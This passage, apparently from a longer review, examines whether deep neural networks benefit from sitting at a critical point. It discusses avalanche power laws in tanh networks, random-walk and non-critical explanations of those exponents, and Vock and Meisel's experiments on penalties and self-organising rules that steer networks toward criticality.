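They define an avalanche as lasting for as many layers as the signal strength √q stays above its value at the input, where q is the signal size. The avalanche's size is the total excess over those layers. They collected about four million avalanches at each of several widths, in tanh networks of 3,000 layers with zero biases and a weight variance slightly above 1. Avalanche size and duration both followed power laws, with exponents of 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration when extrapolated to infinite width. These exponents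 match those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as parts of it flip direction. ResNets gave exponents closer to those of a branching process, though their power laws were less clean.

The same paper proposes an alternative to the edge of chaos as the best place to start. The alternative is based on susceptibility, which is how much the settled signal strength changes when the weight variance changes slightly. Without biases, susceptibility diverges at a weight variance of 1, where the critical line begins. Adding biases makes the peak finite, and the peaks at different bias variances form a second line through the ordered phase. At a bias variance of 0.001, for example, mean-field theory puts the peak at a weight variance of about 1.05 and the edge of chaos at about 1.19.

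To compare this line with training results, the researchers trained networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons. The weight variance at which training began to succeed had a correlation with the position of the peak of 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The trainable region narrowed as the bias variance grew, and on MNIST it had disappeared by a bias variance of about 0.006.

The correlations are less impressive than they seem, because the peak and the start of the trainable region both move to larger weight variances as the biases grow, and two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated whatever the reason. The peak also marks where training starts to work, not where it works best. The theory based on similarities between inputs can also explain the failure at large biases. On the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.006, the product κL is about 14 for 300 layers, far above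 Caesar's compression budget of 2.

### What a power law can show

Even a random walk without drift can produce avalanche exponents. The probability that the walk first returns to its starting level after D steps falls as D^(−3/2). Before returning, it typically wanders about √D away, so the area under its path grows as D^(3/2). The probability of an area S therefore falls as S^(−4/3).

These are almost exactly the exponents of the tanh networks. In *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghavasieh (2025) explains that this is because, at finite width, the logarithm of the signal size performs a random walk from layer to layer. A different activation function, designed so that φ² has a non-zero slope at zero, produced the exponents of a branching process in simulations. The random walk has no drift only at a particular weight variance, so the avalanches do identify a critical point.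 But they show only that signals neither grow nor shrink there in a typical network, which one can measure without avalanches.

Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, found power laws where there was no critical point nearby. They simulated a network of 1,000 spiking neurons in a regime where it recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, with no critical slowing down. Its avalanches still had exponents near 3/2 and 2. Avalanches of different durations also had the same shape after rescaling, which researchers often treat as a further sign of criticality. Touboul and Destexhe then replaced the network with 2,000 unconnected neurons that shared only a fluctuating firing rate, and the results were nearly the same.

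The duration exponent of 2 comes from mixing many different firing rates. Let x be the probability that all neurons are silent in a given time bin. At a constant rate, the probability of an avalanche that lasts D bins is x²(1 − x)^D, which falls exponentially. If the rate drifts slowly and there are many neurons, x varies over time with a density roughly proportional to 1/x. The average is then proportional to

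∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^D dx = 1/((D + 1)(D + 2)),

which falls as D^(−2) for long avalanches.

A stricter test checks how the exponents relate to each other. Near a critical point, the average size of avalanches of duration D should grow as D^γ, where γ = (duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1). The table compares this prediction with the growth measured in each system.

| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Actual γ | Predicted γ |
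|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random walk without drift | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Untrained tanh networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Spiking network away from any transition | 1.42 | 2.11 | 1.50 | 2.64 |
| Independent neurons with a shared rate | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Both of Touboul and Destexhe's non-critical systems fail the test, so passing it is stronger evidence of criticality than the exponents alone. But a single random walk also passes, and it has no interacting parts that could behave collectively as the atoms of a magnet do.

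Defenders of brain criticality have other evidence. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* reports that shuffling the recorded activity destroys the power law, and that the avalanche size at which the power law breaks off changes with the size of the system. The dependence on system size is hard to dismiss, but the shuffling result is weaker evidence because shuffling activity in time would also destroy a shared firing rate. Fitted exponents also depend on choices in the analysis. In human recordings, *Neuronal Avalanches Differ from Wakefulness to Deep Sleep* reports that the size exponent fell from about 3.1 to 1.3 as the time bins grew longer.

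### Moving a network to criticality on purpose

To show that criticality improves performance, an experiment would have to change a network's distance from the critical point while keeping the other causes of accuracy fixed. No study has fully done this.

Vock and Meisel (2025) made the closest attempt. They added a penalty to the loss, proportional to (λ₀ − λ_t)², which pulls λ₀ towards a chosen target λ_t. Without the penalty, networks with two hidden layers had a positive λ₀ throughout training on MNIST. With a target of zero, the networks' test accuracy improved for all four initialisation methods they tried. They also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2 with various penalty strengths, and accuracy was highest when λ₀ ended near zero and the penalty was moderate.

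Unlike the survey of 80 classifiers, this experiment covers both sides of the critical point. But the penalty also has effects besides setting the distance from criticality. When λ₀ would otherwise be positive, it makes the outputs less sensitive to small changes in the image, which can itself reduce overfitting. A network can also satisfy the penalty partly by shrinking its outputs, which makes it less confident. A fairer test would match sensitivity and output scale between the groups, but in a two-layer network these are hard to separate from the way signals travel through the layers.

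The researchers used the same penalty in a test of continual learning, in which a network learned to separate 2,000 pairs of ImageNet classes, one pair after another. With ordinary training, accuracy gradually fell and λ₀ rose. The penalty prevented much of this, as did an existing remedy that resets a few of the least useful neurons during training. When the researchers plotted accuracy against λ₀, results from the two methods fell on the same curve. They call the relationship causal. The agreement between two such different methods is some evidence for this, but both may also prevent other damage, such as weights that keep growing, and the experiment did not control for that.

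Their last test was on model collapse, the decline in quality when a generative model repeatedly trains on its own output. They trained a small image generator on MNIST, then trained each new generator on the previous one's images for 40 generations. After about 25 generations, λ₀ abruptly became negative and the generated images all became alike. A classifier trained on the final generation's images reached only 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, compared with 94.7% with the penalty.

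The penalty clearly works here, but the explanation is partly circular. If a generator produces the same image for every input, its outputs no longer respond to its inputs, so λ₀ must be strongly negative. Becoming subcritical may therefore describe the collapse rather than cause it. The ordinary generator was also closest to λ₀ = 0 between generations 15 and 25, just before it collapsed, when its images had already been getting worse for many generations.

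A later experiment by the same researchers gives the clearest evidence against the strongest form of the principle. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) designed a rule by which each neuron regulates its own incoming weights, much as Natschläger, Bertschinger and Legenstein had done for reservoirs. If a neuron's output varies less across a batch of images than the input pixels do on average, the rule strengthens some of the neuron's incoming weights by a small fixed amount, and if it varies more, the rule weakens them.

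Without any other training, tanh networks with nine hidden layers reached σ = 1 and λ₀ = 0 from both sides, starting from weights between a quarter and twice the standard size. Reaching σ = 1 is almost built into the rule, which pushes every neuron to vary as much as the input. Reaching λ₀ = 0 is less obvious, because no neuron receives any information about the Jacobian of the whole network. The results show that a deep network can organise itself to a critical state, as a sandpile does, if the designer adds suitable feedback.

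Ordinary training does not supply that feedback. When Vock and Meisel trained such networks on MNIST with SGD alone, λ₀ rose steadily above zero. Applying their rule after every SGD step kept λ₀ closer to zero, but the more strongly they applied it, the lower the test accuracy. The networks trained with SGD alone ended up furthest from the critical point and were the most accurate. This does not prove that criticality is harmful, because the rule ignores the task and its weight changes tended to work slightly against those of SGD.
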